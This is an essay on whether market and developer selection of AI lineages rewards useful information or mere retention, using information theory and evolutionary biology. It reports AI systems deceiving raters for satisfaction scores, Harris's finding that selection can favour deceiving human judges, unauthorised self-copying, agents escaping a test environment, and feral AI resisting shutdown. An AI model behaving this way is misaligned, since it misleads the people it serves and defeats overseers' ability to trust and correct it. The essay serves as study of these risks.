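# When selection for persistence rewards AI systems that create useful information

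## What is being asked, and the ideas it rests on

Selection is a change in the make-up of a population that happens because some inherited variants last longer or multiply faster than others. Biologists developed the idea for living things, and have shown that, under certain conditions, information about a changing environment raises a family line's long-run growth by an amount they can measure in bits. AI systems go through a partly similar process, in which companies release them, customers renew or cancel, and developers build new versions from the ones that did well. The question is whether this process favours systems that give people useful information, or just systems that people keep.

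Two hypothetical AI advisers help people manage their savings, and each keeps 90 of every 100 customers from one year to the next. The sound adviser's customers make better decisions because of its advice. The pleasant adviser's customers decide about as well as they would alone, but they enjoy the conversations, and years of their records are in a format that no rival can read (a case of lock-in). If renewals determine which adviser gets another year of funding and a successor, selection keeps both. Selection distinguishes between them only if the difference in their customers' finances affects how long the advisers last or how often someone copies them.

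Both advisers are plausible. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) reports a simulation by Taha Choukhmane and colleagues in which AI models came close to the sound adviser. The researchers collected questions from 1,000 people, gave them to ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and applied the answers to virtual households from age 22 to 90. Households following the advice came closer than real people do to the saving and investing that standard economic models recommend, but the advice handled sudden changes in income badly.

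A trial of personal advice had a different result. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK residents talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of the people who had sought advice said they had followed it, yet their well-being was no better than the control group's. The advice may have helped in ways the trial missed, since participants had only one short conversation and well-being is a broad measure. Still, the 76% doesn't measure how much the advice helped.

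### What selection requires

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differential propagation), and parents who leave many descendants tend to have offspring who do the same (inheritance). While all three hold, the population changes.

Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so traits can be passed on through culture as well as genes. Selection also doesn't require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat will still change in proportion if one divides faster. Similarly, the mix of AI systems in use can shift even while every AI company is gaining customers.

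Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, deliberately created the three conditions. Twenty agents, all running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic problems for pay. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before a conversation starts. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market, and its replacement got a reworded copy of the prompt used by one of the five most profitable survivors. The rewording supplied variation, the copying supplied inheritance, and bankruptcy and replacement supplied differential propagation. For comparison, the researchers also ran a version in which they removed two agents at random each round and chose at random whose prompts to copy. Prompts could still drift in that version, but not through selection, because no prompt had an advantage.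 The agents never learned the payment rule and got no feedback, so the process did not rely on any agent wanting to stay in business.

The third condition needs care when applied to AI outside the laboratory. Lewontin's 1970 version requires success itself to be heritable. A new model may well succeed because its predecessor did, but perhaps only because both are offered through the same app with the same large audience. Success would then be heritable for reasons unrelated to the quality of the models' answers. Lewontin's 1985 restatement, which the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes, instead requires the varying traits to be partly heritable. That wording is the better guide here because applying it means naming a trait, then asking whether successors inherit it and whether it affects how many successors there are.

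The AI safety textbook section *Evolutionary Pressures* applies the same conditions to AI and predicts that people will copy the more "useful-seeming" models. "Seeming" is accurate because developers choose which model to build on using benchmark scores, ratings and sales figures, all of which can fail to reflect how well the model served its users.

### What could be the thing selected

An AI lineage is a line of systems that pass on traits. Several things could count as that line, and one can persist while another dies out.

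| Candidate | What carries over | What multiplies or ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | An exact or fine-tuned copy | Downloads, hosting, retirement |
| Model family | Weights, architecture and data common to several releases | The developer's choice of what to build on next |
| Training recipe | Methods and data mixes, which also travel between laboratories | Adoption by other developers |
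| System prompt | Text, copied and edited | Reuse or rewriting by operators |
| Persona (a character with a name and manner) | A style that can outlive the model beneath it | Users' attachment, the developer's decision to keep it |
| Product | Interface, stored user data, price | Subscriptions and cancellations |
| Company | Staff, money, customers | Investment, profit, bankruptcy |

If the pleasant adviser's owner swaps the underlying model for a cheaper one and no customers leave, the product has persisted without its original weights. Whatever kept the customers, such as the tone or the stored records, belongs to the product, so their loyalty creates no selection pressure for weights that are good at finance.

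The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes a distinction in the philosophy of biology between replicators, which get copied, and interactors, which interact as a whole with their environment and so cause some replicators to multiply more than others. Weights, recipes and prompts are natural replicators. The product that customers use is the interactor, and it combines all of these with a brand and a price.

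Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, treats whole trained models and their lineages as the units of selection. Training within a single run counts as development, like an organism growing up. Selection happens when people copy, fine-tune, distil or abandon finished models. This separates two easily confused pressures: the training objective, which shapes one model, and the benchmarks, sales and user preferences that affect which models have successors. Dalla Riva adds that the assumptions behind the evolutionary mathematics are more plausible for small laboratory populations than for commercial markets. Researchers still dispute how far AI systems evolve at all.

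The growth model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) counts compute in fixed units called "instances", each enough to run one copy of a reference model. A lineage is all the instances that share an inherited policy, such as those of a model family or a training recipe. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which Lo and Zhao put at roughly three months to a year.

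### Lasting, reproducing and growing

Persistence means continuing to exist, whether by lasting unchanged, being maintained or being copied. An old model that a bank keeps running for one internal task persists, even though it has no descendants.

Reproduction means producing new systems that inherit traits. A prompt template that thousands of developers paste into their apps reproduces very well, even if each app lasts only a month.

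A lineage's growth factor is its size in one generation divided by its size in the generation before. Its long-run growth rate is the average of the logarithm of that factor over generations, and this rate determines which lineage comes to dominate. A small invented example shows why the rate uses the logarithm.

Suppose each release cycle is equally likely to be good or bad. A bold lineage triples in a good cycle and shrinks to a fifth of its size in a bad one, while a cautious lineage grows by a factor of 1.3 in either. The bold lineage has the higher average growth factor per cycle, (3 + 0.2)/2 = 1.6. But if both start with 1,000 copies and go through ten good cycles and ten bad ones, the bold lineage ends with 1,000 × 3¹⁰ × 0.2¹⁰, or about 6 copies, and the cautious one with 1,000 × 1.3²⁰, or about 190,000.

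Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and over many cycles the sum settles near the average logarithm times the number of cycles. In base 2 that average is about −0.37 per cycle for the bold lineage and +0.38 for the cautious one. The figure of 1.6 is correct as an average over all possible histories, and by that average the bold lineage grows about 12,000-fold in twenty cycles. But a few very lucky histories account for nearly all of that growth, and the bold lineage finishes ahead of the cautious one in only about 6% of all histories.

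All this depends on the whole lineage having its good and bad cycles together. If each copy's cycles were independent, about half the copies in a large lineage would triple each cycle while the other half shrank, and the lineage would grow by a factor of 1.6 after all. *The fitness value of information*, by Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann, makes the same point about droughts and spring rains, which reach every plant in the same year. Lo and Zhao stress that copies of one AI model can also fail together, because they share weights and infrastructure. Their companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), describes the extreme case, in which only one of two actions succeeds in each generation. A lineage that always picks the same action dies out the first time the other succeeds, because a single growth factor of zero leaves no copies, however high the average growth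 was.

### Measuring information in bits

Entropy is Claude Shannon's measure of how uncertain an outcome is. If the state of the world E takes the value e with probability p(e), its entropy is

H(E) = −Σ p(e) log₂ p(e).

A year that is equally likely to be wet or dry has an entropy of 1 bit. If nine years in ten were wet, the entropy would be about 0.47 bits, because a guess of "wet" would usually be right.

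A forecast is a cue C that has something to do with E. The uncertainty that remains, on average, after seeing the cue is the conditional entropy, H(E|C), and mutual information is the difference the cue makes:

I(E;C) = H(E) − H(E|C).

If the forecast is right 80% of the time, in wet and dry years alike, the chances once it is out are 80 to 20. The remaining uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits, so the forecast has removed about 0.28 bits. A coin toss would already be right half the time, so this is less than many people would expect from 80% accuracy.

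Relative entropy, also called Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far a probability distribution q that someone believes or acts on lies from the true distribution p:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(e) log₂ [p(e)/q(e)].

Relative entropy is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the forecast is for a wet year, so the true chances are 80 to 20. Someone who ignores the forecast and stays at 50 to 50 is 0.28 bits from the truth. This matches the earlier figure because mutual information is the average relative entropy between what one should believe with the cue and what one would believe without it. Someone who treats the same forecast as 99% certain is about 0.62 bits from the truth, further than the person who ignored it. An adviser that overstates the certainty of a sound forecast can therefore leave its audience worse informed than if it had said nothing.

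### When information is useful

Mutual information counts bits regardless of what they are about. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues point out that knowing when the sun rises on Mars is as much information as knowing when it rises on Earth, though hardly any species on Earth has a use for the Martian time. The measure does not require anyone to understand the cue either. A forecast that is wrong 80% of the time also carries 0.28 bits, but only a user who has worked out that it should be reversed can use them.

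Useful information, by contrast, lets its user act better, judged by the user's later outcomes and not their approval at the time. Suppose a farmer chooses each year between a thirsty crop, which yields 5 in a wet year and 1 in a dry one, and a hardy crop, which yields 1 in a wet year and 3 in a dry one. (Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues use these payoffs for an organism with two possible forms.) The farmer can store grain, so harvests add up from year to year and the plain average is the right measure. If wet and dry years are equally likely and there is no forecast, the thirsty crop is the better choice, with an average yield of 3. A perfect forecast would raise the average to 4, and the 80% forecast would raise it to 3.4.

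A forecast that is right 60% of the time carries about 0.03 bits of information, but it is worth nothing to this farmer. Even when it predicts a dry year, the thirsty crop still yields more on average, 2.6 against 2.2, so the farmer plants the same crop with or without the forecast.

The part of the definition about approval rests on evidence that approval and true benefit can move in opposite directions. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained language models to advise shoppers. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers adjust a model towards the answers that raters prefer. Here the raters judged each conversation as soon as it ended. The researchers scored true benefit separately: −1 for buying something that lacked the feature the shopper needed, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. During training, satisfaction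 rose while true benefit fell below zero, so on average the shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. One trained model told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two products had it, when neither did. When the raters instead saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the conversation, satisfaction and benefit rose together. Language models played the shoppers and raters in training, so the size of the gap may not carry over to real customers, though a user study with people also favoured the method that showed raters the outcome first.

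Real users' impressions are also imperfect evidence of usefulness, because they may partly reflect familiarity. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Repeated exposure affected how useful they found the chatbot more than tailoring its answers to them did.

### Information a system uses and information it supplies

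The biological work on information and growth starts from examples such as desert plants. In many years too little rain falls for the plant to reproduce, so a seed that can detect some sign of the coming season can time its germination better. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues define the fitness value of such a cue as the largest loss of fitness that natural selection would favour in exchange for the ability to detect the cue and respond. In their model this value never exceeds the mutual information between cue and environment, and in some cases equals it. The same lineage bears that loss, acts on the cue and grows as a result.

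When an AI system advises a farmer, the system holds the forecast, but the farmer plants the crop and gets the extra grain. Own-use information is information that a system uses for its own growth, and supplied information is information that it gives to someone else. The biological theorem is about own-use information, whereas being helpful means supplying information. We can therefore measure how much the 80% forecast benefits the farmer and still not know how it affects the adviser's lineage. The farmer might renew the subscription out of gratitude, or might cancel because the advice was good enough that there is nothing left to learn from the adviser.

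AI systems depend on people for money, electricity and repair, but Lo and Zhao show that helping people gives a lineage of AI systems an edge only if enough of the return comes back to that lineage in particular. Suppose good advice makes the whole population richer, and the population spends the extra money on AI of every kind. The lineage that gave the advice used its own resources to do so, but its rivals gain just as much. In Lo and Zhao's model, when people's support reaches helpful and unhelpful systems equally often, selection favours no helpfulness at all, however large the benefit to humanity.

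AI companies have plenty of own-use information too. A system that can tell which customers are about to cancel and offers them a discount is using information about its environment, much as the seed does. The pleasant adviser could learn what each of its customers likes to hear. Under the conditions of the biological theorem, selection would favour a system that becomes very well informed about its customers, even if the customers learn nothing about their savings.

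## Whether AI systems are under selection, and who does the selecting

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes the best-known argument that natural selection acts on AI. He predicts that the most influential AI systems will be selfish, with no motivation to cooperate with people. If he is right, a lineage of AI advisers would supply useful information only as long as it had no better way to keep its customers. The argument has three premises, and critics disagree about which one fails.

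### The case for selfish machines

Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. Many systems exist, they differ from one another, and developers keep and copy the features of those that do well. Users add more variation through their instructions. One company may tell its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible one may tell its agent not to get caught.

The next premise is that competition will make selection strong enough to override developers' intentions. In Hendrycks's scenario, people check an agent's work carefully at first. After months or years without making a correction, they drop the checks to save money, and companies that keep checking fall behind. AI systems also start to design their own successors, and a generation could then last minutes.

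Finally, Hendrycks holds that selection tends to favour selfish traits, mostly because selfish agents have more options. An agent that will break the law when it benefits from doing so can do everything a law-abiding agent can do and more, so it should win more often. Biologists know several ways in which selection can produce altruism, including kinship and reciprocity, but Hendrycks doubts that they will make AI systems generous towards people. "Selfish" here describes a trait's effects, not feelings. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the word to any trait that expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI therefore counts as selfish if it helps engineers build a smarter model that they understand less well, even if it did exactly what they asked.

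The point about options overlooks that extra options help an agent only if nobody reacts to its having them. Many customers would pay more for an adviser that cannot lie to them than for one that lies when it is profitable, and a company whose agent breaks the law may lose its contracts. So whether the less constrained agent wins depends on what the people choosing between agents can see and what they want.

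Ramsey and Tao (2026) reject the premise about selfishness but still regard evolving AI as a threat, as the title of their paper in *Philosophy of Science* indicates (*Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*). Selection can do damage without selfishness. When Pilgrim and colleagues charged their arithmetic agents for every piece of text they produced, the market selected for terse agents that got most of their sums wrong.

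### People as breeders

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but argue that little follows from this. The conditions are a minimum, and a process that meets them can be more or less Darwinian. They use a framework by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who compares evolving populations along several dimensions. These include how faithfully offspring reproduce their parents' traits and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than on accident. In the textbook cases of natural selection, copying is faithful but imperfect, most changes are small, and individuals inherit from only a few parents.

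AI development differs from those cases. Engineers change a model on purpose, often in large steps, with at least some idea of what the change will do. They also borrow from rival laboratories, which mixes the lines of descent. Boudry and Friederich consider intelligent direction the most important difference, and compare AI development to animal breeding.

Boudry and Friederich reject Hendrycks's step from market competition to selfish traits, because harsh selection can also produce docility. Breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or at least did not let them have puppies, and this made dogs gentler. In the same way, companies that compete fiercely for customers who want obedient software may end up breeding obedient software. Boudry's article for Human Progress defines domestication by control over reproduction, which makes house cats only partly domesticated, since most of them roam.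 It also mentions pit bulls, which people bred to be aggressive towards other animals, so breeders do not always select for docility.

The reassurance depends on humans supervising how AI systems reproduce. If highly intelligent systems "went feral" and reproduced without that supervision, competition would favour those that resisted attempts to switch them off. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this could be a grave danger.

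The comparison with domestication simplifies the biology. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, argue that domestic species came out of a wider range of interactions than human control. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domestic plants and animals return to the wild, adds that keeping and spreading organisms changes them in unintended ways as well as deliberate ones. A company could likewise control every release of its model and still select for traits it didn't intend.

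*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry's essay on the evolution of AI, describes how companies, regulators and consumers all push for software that obeys and assists people, so much so that it can become timid and sycophantic. Boudry uses this to show how far today's AI is from being selfish. It also looks like an example of selection that doesn't reward useful information, because a sycophantic adviser is thoroughly domesticated, yet its customers learn nothing when it tells them they are right.

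### The exchange in PNAS

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, *PNAS*, April 2026) examines AI systems whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves evolve. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without anyone directing it. Tierra, a program in which pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, is a small, safely contained example of an ecosystem. It has produced parasites, and parasites of those parasites, though nobody set out to reward parasitism.

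Müller and colleagues worry about the traits people are breeding AI for, though they do not claim that it has already escaped its breeders. Farmers chose cattle for milk and maize for the size of the plant, and neither trait affects a farmer's ability to control the cattle or the maize. Developers, however, choose AI systems for cognitive capacity, which is what gives people control over other species. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarises the paper's further argument that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Escape does not require great intelligence, since even the rabies virus, which has none, manipulates mammals.

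Boudry's letter to the journal in response, *Domesticated, not feral*, condenses the longer essay. Boudry argues that greater capacity does not bring a desire to dominate, and gives the example of chess computers, which now far surpass the best grandmasters but have not become harder to control. The example is weaker than it looks because a chess computer's skill is confined to chess, whereas a general-purpose model can also become better at persuading people, breaking into computers and recognising when its developers are testing it.

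Their disagreement about who does the selecting bears more directly on useful information. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify it, and Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. The original developer may have selected for docility, but a platform that later uses the model may select for engagement, or for text that gets past filters. Boudry replies that selection by many different people is still breeding. Thousands of people with different tastes produced the breeds of dog, and he argues that a similar variety of tastes makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type. People who breed AI to be addictive may well cause harm, as tobacco companies have, but Boudry attributes that harm to human aims such as profit rather than to blind evolution.

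Boudry seems right that this is not blind evolution, but the comparison with tobacco suggests that human selection doesn't guarantee useful information. Cigarette makers designed their product to be appealing and addictive, and customers kept buying it and became ill. People made the choices at every stage. The pleasant adviser could keep its customers in the same way.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventing grave harm. They want governments to plan for the worst case because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse. They also stand by their argument that, as AI systems become more complex, developers will have to judge them by their outward behaviour (in biological terms, their phenotype), and rare but catastrophic failures may not show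 up in tests. For example, if a hypothetical model goes badly wrong in one conversation in a million, a test of 100,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing the fault. A service that handles ten million conversations a day would have about ten such failures a day.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that the precautionary principle neglects the benefits people lose by going without a technology. Boudry largely agrees with Müller and colleagues about testing, and answers that breeders have always worked that way, choosing dogs for thousands of years with no knowledge of genetics. But the breeder usually lived with the dog, so the person who decided whether it would have puppies could see if it had a bad temper. When a model gives bad financial advice, the customer feels the effects, perhaps years later, and the developer who decides which model gets a successor may never hear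 of them.

Boudry also denies that language models deceive in the biological sense. A moth with deceptive wing markings leaves more offspring because of them, whereas a deployed model's propagation, on Boudry's account, doesn't depend on whether anyone believes it. That may be true of one copy in one conversation, but it doesn't hold for a lineage. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, advisers earned rising satisfaction scores while they served shoppers worse, and those scores determined how the model changed. A misleading habit can spread through later versions even if no system itself ever benefited from misleading anyone.

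How close AI is to going feral is disputed. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they did so without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. They add that this is not yet a result of evolution. Readers of Boudry's second essay raised an incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. None of these cases is a feral lineage, which would require copies that keep running, vary and outmultiply one another without anyone's permission, but they make it harder to assume that humans control reproduction. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to have a measurable test for the change from breeding to ecosystem. The test would cover both the model and the software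 around it, to determine whether the whole arrangement has become able to evolve.

### When AI systems design their successors

Control can also be divided, with people deciding which systems receive computing power while the systems write the next generation. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, works out what selection would do under this arrangement. Lo and Zhao study a related case, which they call agent-directed evolution, where agents control how much effort goes into searching for new variants.

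Harris represents all possible programs as points on a branching tree, where each program leads to the successors it might design. Program m designs program n with probability Q(n,m), which depends only on how m works. People choose m's fitness f(m), meaning the computing resources they give to its descendants. If y(m,t) is the amount of program m in generation t, the next generation is

y(n,t+1) = Σₘ Q(n,m) f(m) y(m,t).

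Fitness need not rise over time, because people control f but not Q. Suppose one program has a fitness of 4 but designs poor successors, so all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Another program and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, the first program's line has grown fourfold and the second's has grown 1,024-fold. The two lines differ in what Harris calls the lineage exponent, which is the long-run geometric mean, over generations, of the average fitness of a program's descendants. Its logarithm is the lineage's long-run growth rate.

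Two further assumptions give a firmer result. The first is that fitness has an upper limit. The second, which Harris calls η-locking, is roughly that every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. Under these assumptions, the population concentrates on the highest fitness of any reachable program.

Whether people should welcome this depends on what fitness consists of. Suppose human judges allocate computing power, and a program's fitness is its real capability plus its success at deceiving them. A program with 8 points of capability and none of deception loses to one with 7 of capability and 3 of deception, and both lose to one with 8 and 3. Harris proves that selection then favours capability and deception together. The judges get more capable systems, so they could easily believe their method was working.

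Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task. Programs would then have no judge to deceive. An objective criterion would not guarantee that the task was the right one, since the charge for text in Pilgrim and colleagues' market was also objective. Harris's model also leaves out communication between AI systems, and its programs cannot adapt their designs to what people or other systems do.

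### Four stages of selection

Several people and processes do the selecting. An adviser first goes through training, in which an algorithm scores batches of its answers and then adjusts the network's weights through gradient updates. Computations inside the network that led to high scores gain influence over later answers, and others lose it. Parts of a network do not have offspring, so this is selection only by analogy, and Dalla Riva treats it as development. But similar reasoning applies. A behavioural selection model of training traces what each pattern of computation causes the system to do, and which of those actions increase the pattern's influence.

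Suppose raters score the adviser's answers as soon as they read them. An adviser that aimed for high scores would do very well. So would one that had a long-term goal of its own and gave raters the answers they liked until its release. An adviser with only a collection of narrow habits, such as agreeing with confident customers and always giving exact figures, could do equally well if the habits covered every situation in training. An adviser that aimed only to inform people would lose points whenever the truth displeased a rater. Motives that produce the same answers get the same training scores, but they may produce very different answers after release, when the situations change and there is more to gain.

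This analysis omits reflection, which might influence a system's motives more than selection does. A capable system could reason about its own motives and revise them. Its motives could also keep changing after release, through memory and contact with other copies, much as culture has given people aims that their ancestors' environment does not explain. Developers also shape a model's character directly, for example by training it on written descriptions of how it should behave, and scores alone explain little of the result. It would therefore be a mistake to infer a system's motives from its reward alone.

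Selection in the strict sense begins when the developer decides which version of a model to release and which to build on. This is the most deliberate stage, and staff can reject a profitable version on principle. Boudry argues that this selection works well, because laboratories respond to signs of deception by retraining their models and selecting against deception in later releases. The decision still depends on which tests the developer thought to run.

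Customers then choose among products. They know things that no test covers, such as whether the advice suited their circumstances. But the person who chooses a product is not always the person who uses its information. If a bank buys an AI adviser for its account holders, it may renew the contract because the adviser costs less than a call centre, whatever happens to the account holders' savings.

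Finally, other developers copy what succeeds. Hendrycks expects companies with less capable designs to copy more capable ones, but a company can only copy what it can observe or obtain. A rival can see the adviser's tone, price and popularity, and can train a model on its answers. But it has no record of whether the customers ended up richer, so it may copy the friendly manner without the careful forecasting.

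Lineages can therefore face opposite selection pressures at different stages. A developer might release the sound adviser because it scored higher on a test of financial knowledge, then a year later build its successor from the pleasant one because more customers had paid for it.

### What a breeder can measure

An equation that George Price published in 1972, which Harris derives for the standard biological model, makes it possible to state exactly when selection raises a trait. Let z be the trait, f an individual's fitness and f̄ the average fitness of the population. From one generation to the next, the average of z changes by

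Δz̄ = Cov(f/f̄, z) + (the average change in z between parent and offspring).

The covariance is the whole contribution of selection, and it is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more descendants. The other term is an average over parents, weighted by the number of offspring each leaves.

In the example of the two advisers, let z be the share of customers' decisions that an adviser improves, with 0.8 for the sound adviser and 0.2 for the pleasant one. There are equal numbers of each, so the average is 0.5. If both have the same growth factor, the covariance is zero and selection doesn't change the average. Suppose instead that a developer asks customers how much they enjoyed their conversations and gives more successors to the advisers they enjoyed more, so that the pleasant line has a growth factor of 1.2 and the sound line 0.9. The pleasant line then makes up 57%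 of the population, and the average falls to about 0.46. The population now gives less useful information, even though people did all the selecting and none of them wanted worse advice.

Engineers can work against this through the other term. If they improve every successor by 0.1, the average rises to about 0.56, even though selection still pulls it down. Boudry and Friederich are right to stress that AI development has direction, since developers who care about accuracy can build it in. But they would have to do so again in each generation for as long as enjoyment determined which line grew, and they would need some way to tell whether their changes had improved anyone's decisions.

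Selecting AI systems for accurate information is easier in some fields than in others. People who rely on a weather forecast find out the next day whether it was right, so a developer can score a forecasting model against the actual weather. Pension advice may take thirty years to prove good or bad. At Lo and Zhao's pace of three months to a year per generation, the AI adviser's lineage would have gone through at least thirty generations by then, selected on something other than how the advice turned out. For a desert plant, selection depends on the outcome without a rater's judgment. If its seeds germinate in a year that turns out too dry, they die.

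## How information raises long-run growth in biology

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, gave the first proof that information can set a growth rate. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before the bookmaker hears them. The teams are equally matched, so the bookmaker offers even money.

Claude Shannon had shown that a noisy channel has a rate, in bits, at which a suitable code can carry messages with almost no errors. Engineers were also using that rate to judge equipment such as radar, where nobody chooses a code, and Kelly, who worked at Bell Labs, thought they had not justified this. He used the gambler story to give the rate a meaning that doesn't depend on coding, because a better wire makes the gambler richer.

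If the wire is never wrong, the gambler should stake everything on every game. The money doubles each time, which is a growth rate of 1 bit per bet.

Now suppose the wire is right only 80% of the time. Staking everything still gives the highest average, 1.6 times the money per bet. But the first wrong message ruins the gambler, and the chance of getting through 20 bets without one is about 1%. Kelly's gambler instead stakes a fixed fraction ℓ of the money each time, so that a win multiplies it by 1 + ℓ and a loss by 1 − ℓ. If the wire is right with probability q and wrong with probability p, the long-run growth rate is

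G = q log₂(1 + ℓ) + p log₂(1 − ℓ).

The growth rate is highest when ℓ = q − p, which here means staking 60% of the money. It is then 0.28 bits per bet, or about 21%, which equals the mutual information between the message and the result. Kelly proved that the two are equal for any number of outcomes, provided the odds are fair and both the results and the wire's errors are independent from one bet to the next. If the odds are unfair but the bookmaker takes no cut, the gambler may grow richer even without a wire, and the wire still adds the same number of bits per bet.

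The result depends on reinvestment, so bits measure the value of information only for something that multiplies. Kelly described a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest average return, because his winnings add up instead of compounding and a bad week costs him only a dollar. The farmer with stored grain was in the same position.

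### From money to offspring

In *Shannon Information and Biological Fitness* (2004), Bergstrom and Lachmann applied Kelly's mathematics to the growth of biological populations. They replaced the gambler's money with a population and the bets with phenotypes, the forms an organism can develop into. They also considered organisms that can survive in the wrong form for their environment. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues later gave a fuller derivation, including a proof for imperfect cues, a case the earlier paper had covered only in footnotes.

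In the simplest version, each year brings one of several environments, and environment e has probability p(e). Years are independent of one another, and every member of the population faces the same one. Only one phenotype survives in each environment, and each individual that has it leaves d(e) offspring. A lineage's strategy is the fraction x(e) of its members that develop into the phenotype suited to e. A year of type e therefore multiplies the lineage by d(e)x(e), and its long-run growth rate is

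g(x) = Σ p(e) log₂ [d(e) x(e)].

Adding and subtracting Σ p(e) log₂ p(e) splits this into three parts:

g(x) = Σ p(e) log₂ d(e) − H(E) − D(p‖x).

The first part is the average log payoff, which is how fast the lineage would grow if every member always had the right phenotype. From this we subtract the entropy of the environment, which is the growth lost by not knowing which environment will come next. The last part is the relative entropy between the environment and the strategy. It is the further growth lost by dividing the members among phenotypes in the wrong proportions, and is the only part that depends on the strategy.

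Relative entropy is zero when x(e) = p(e), so the best strategy is to match the fractions to the probabilities. If three years in ten are dry, 30% of the members should develop into the dry-year form. This is proportional betting, a form of what biologists call bet-hedging, which means spreading a lineage over several phenotypes.

The payoffs don't affect the best proportions. If payoffs in wet years became ten times as large, every lineage with some wet-year members would grow ten times as much in a wet year as before. All their growth rates would rise by the same amount, so the best strategy would still be the best. Kelly's gambler ignores the posted odds for the same reason. But the payoffs do affect whether the lineage survives. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) points out that a lineage grows only if the log payoff exceeds the entropy. With ten equally likely environments, for example, each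 survivor must leave more than ten offspring.

Suppose now that every member detects the same cue C before developing. After a particular cue c the probabilities are p(e|c), and the same argument applies to them, so the best strategy is x(e|c) = p(e|c). Averaged over all the cues, the cost of uncertainty falls from H(E) to H(E|C), and the growth rate rises by

H(E) − H(E|C) = I(E;C).

The fitness value of the cue is exactly its mutual information with the environment.

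### A worked example

Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues describe a case with two environments, which we can call wet and dry years. An organism of the wet-year form leaves 7 offspring in a wet year and none in a dry one, and an organism of the dry-year form leaves 3.5 in a dry year and none in a wet one.

If wet and dry years are equally likely, the growth rate with a perfect cue is the average log payoff, ½ log₂ 7 + ½ log₂ 3.5, or about 2.31 bits. Without a cue, the lineage should split evenly, so it grows by a factor of 3.5 in wet years and 1.75 in dry ones. Its growth rate is then about 1.31 bits, which is lower by exactly 1 bit, the entropy of the year type.

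A lineage that made 90% of its members the wet-year form, because wet years yield more offspring, would grow much more slowly. The relative entropy between 50–50 and 90–10 is about 0.74 bits, which reduces the growth rate to 0.57.

A cue that is right 80% of the time adds 0.28 bits per generation to a lineage's growth rate if the lineage shifts to an 80–20 split in favour of whichever year the cue predicts. After ten generations, the lineage is typically 2^2.8, or about seven, times as large as a similar one that ignores the cue. But if it responds as though the cue were 99% reliable, its growth rate falls to about 0.97 bits, which is lower than if it had ignored the cue. The cue raises the growth rate by the full mutual information only if the lineage responds to it in the best way.

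Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues explain the result by counting survivors. Suppose there are ten equally likely environments and a mismatch is always fatal. If a lineage divides its members evenly among the ten matching phenotypes, a tenth of them survive. A 1-bit cue narrows the possible environments to five, so a fifth survive, twice as many as without the cue. When the environments are not equally likely, the same counting works for long sequences of years. Over N years, about 2^(N·H(E)) sequences of environments could typically occur, and only the line of descent with the matching series of phenotypes survives. A cue each year reduces the number of sequences the lineage must allow for by a factor of 2^(N·I(E;C)), and the surviving share rises by the same factor.

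### When the wrong phenotype survives

A mismatched form often leaves fewer offspring rather than none. The second example uses the same numbers as the farmer's crops. The wet-year form leaves 5 offspring in a wet year and 1 in a dry one, and the dry-year form leaves 1 and 3. If wet and dry years are equally likely and there is no cue, the best strategy is to make 62.5% of the members the wet-year form. The lineage then multiplies by 3.5 in wet years and 1.75 in dry ones, so its growth rate is the same 1.31 bits as before.

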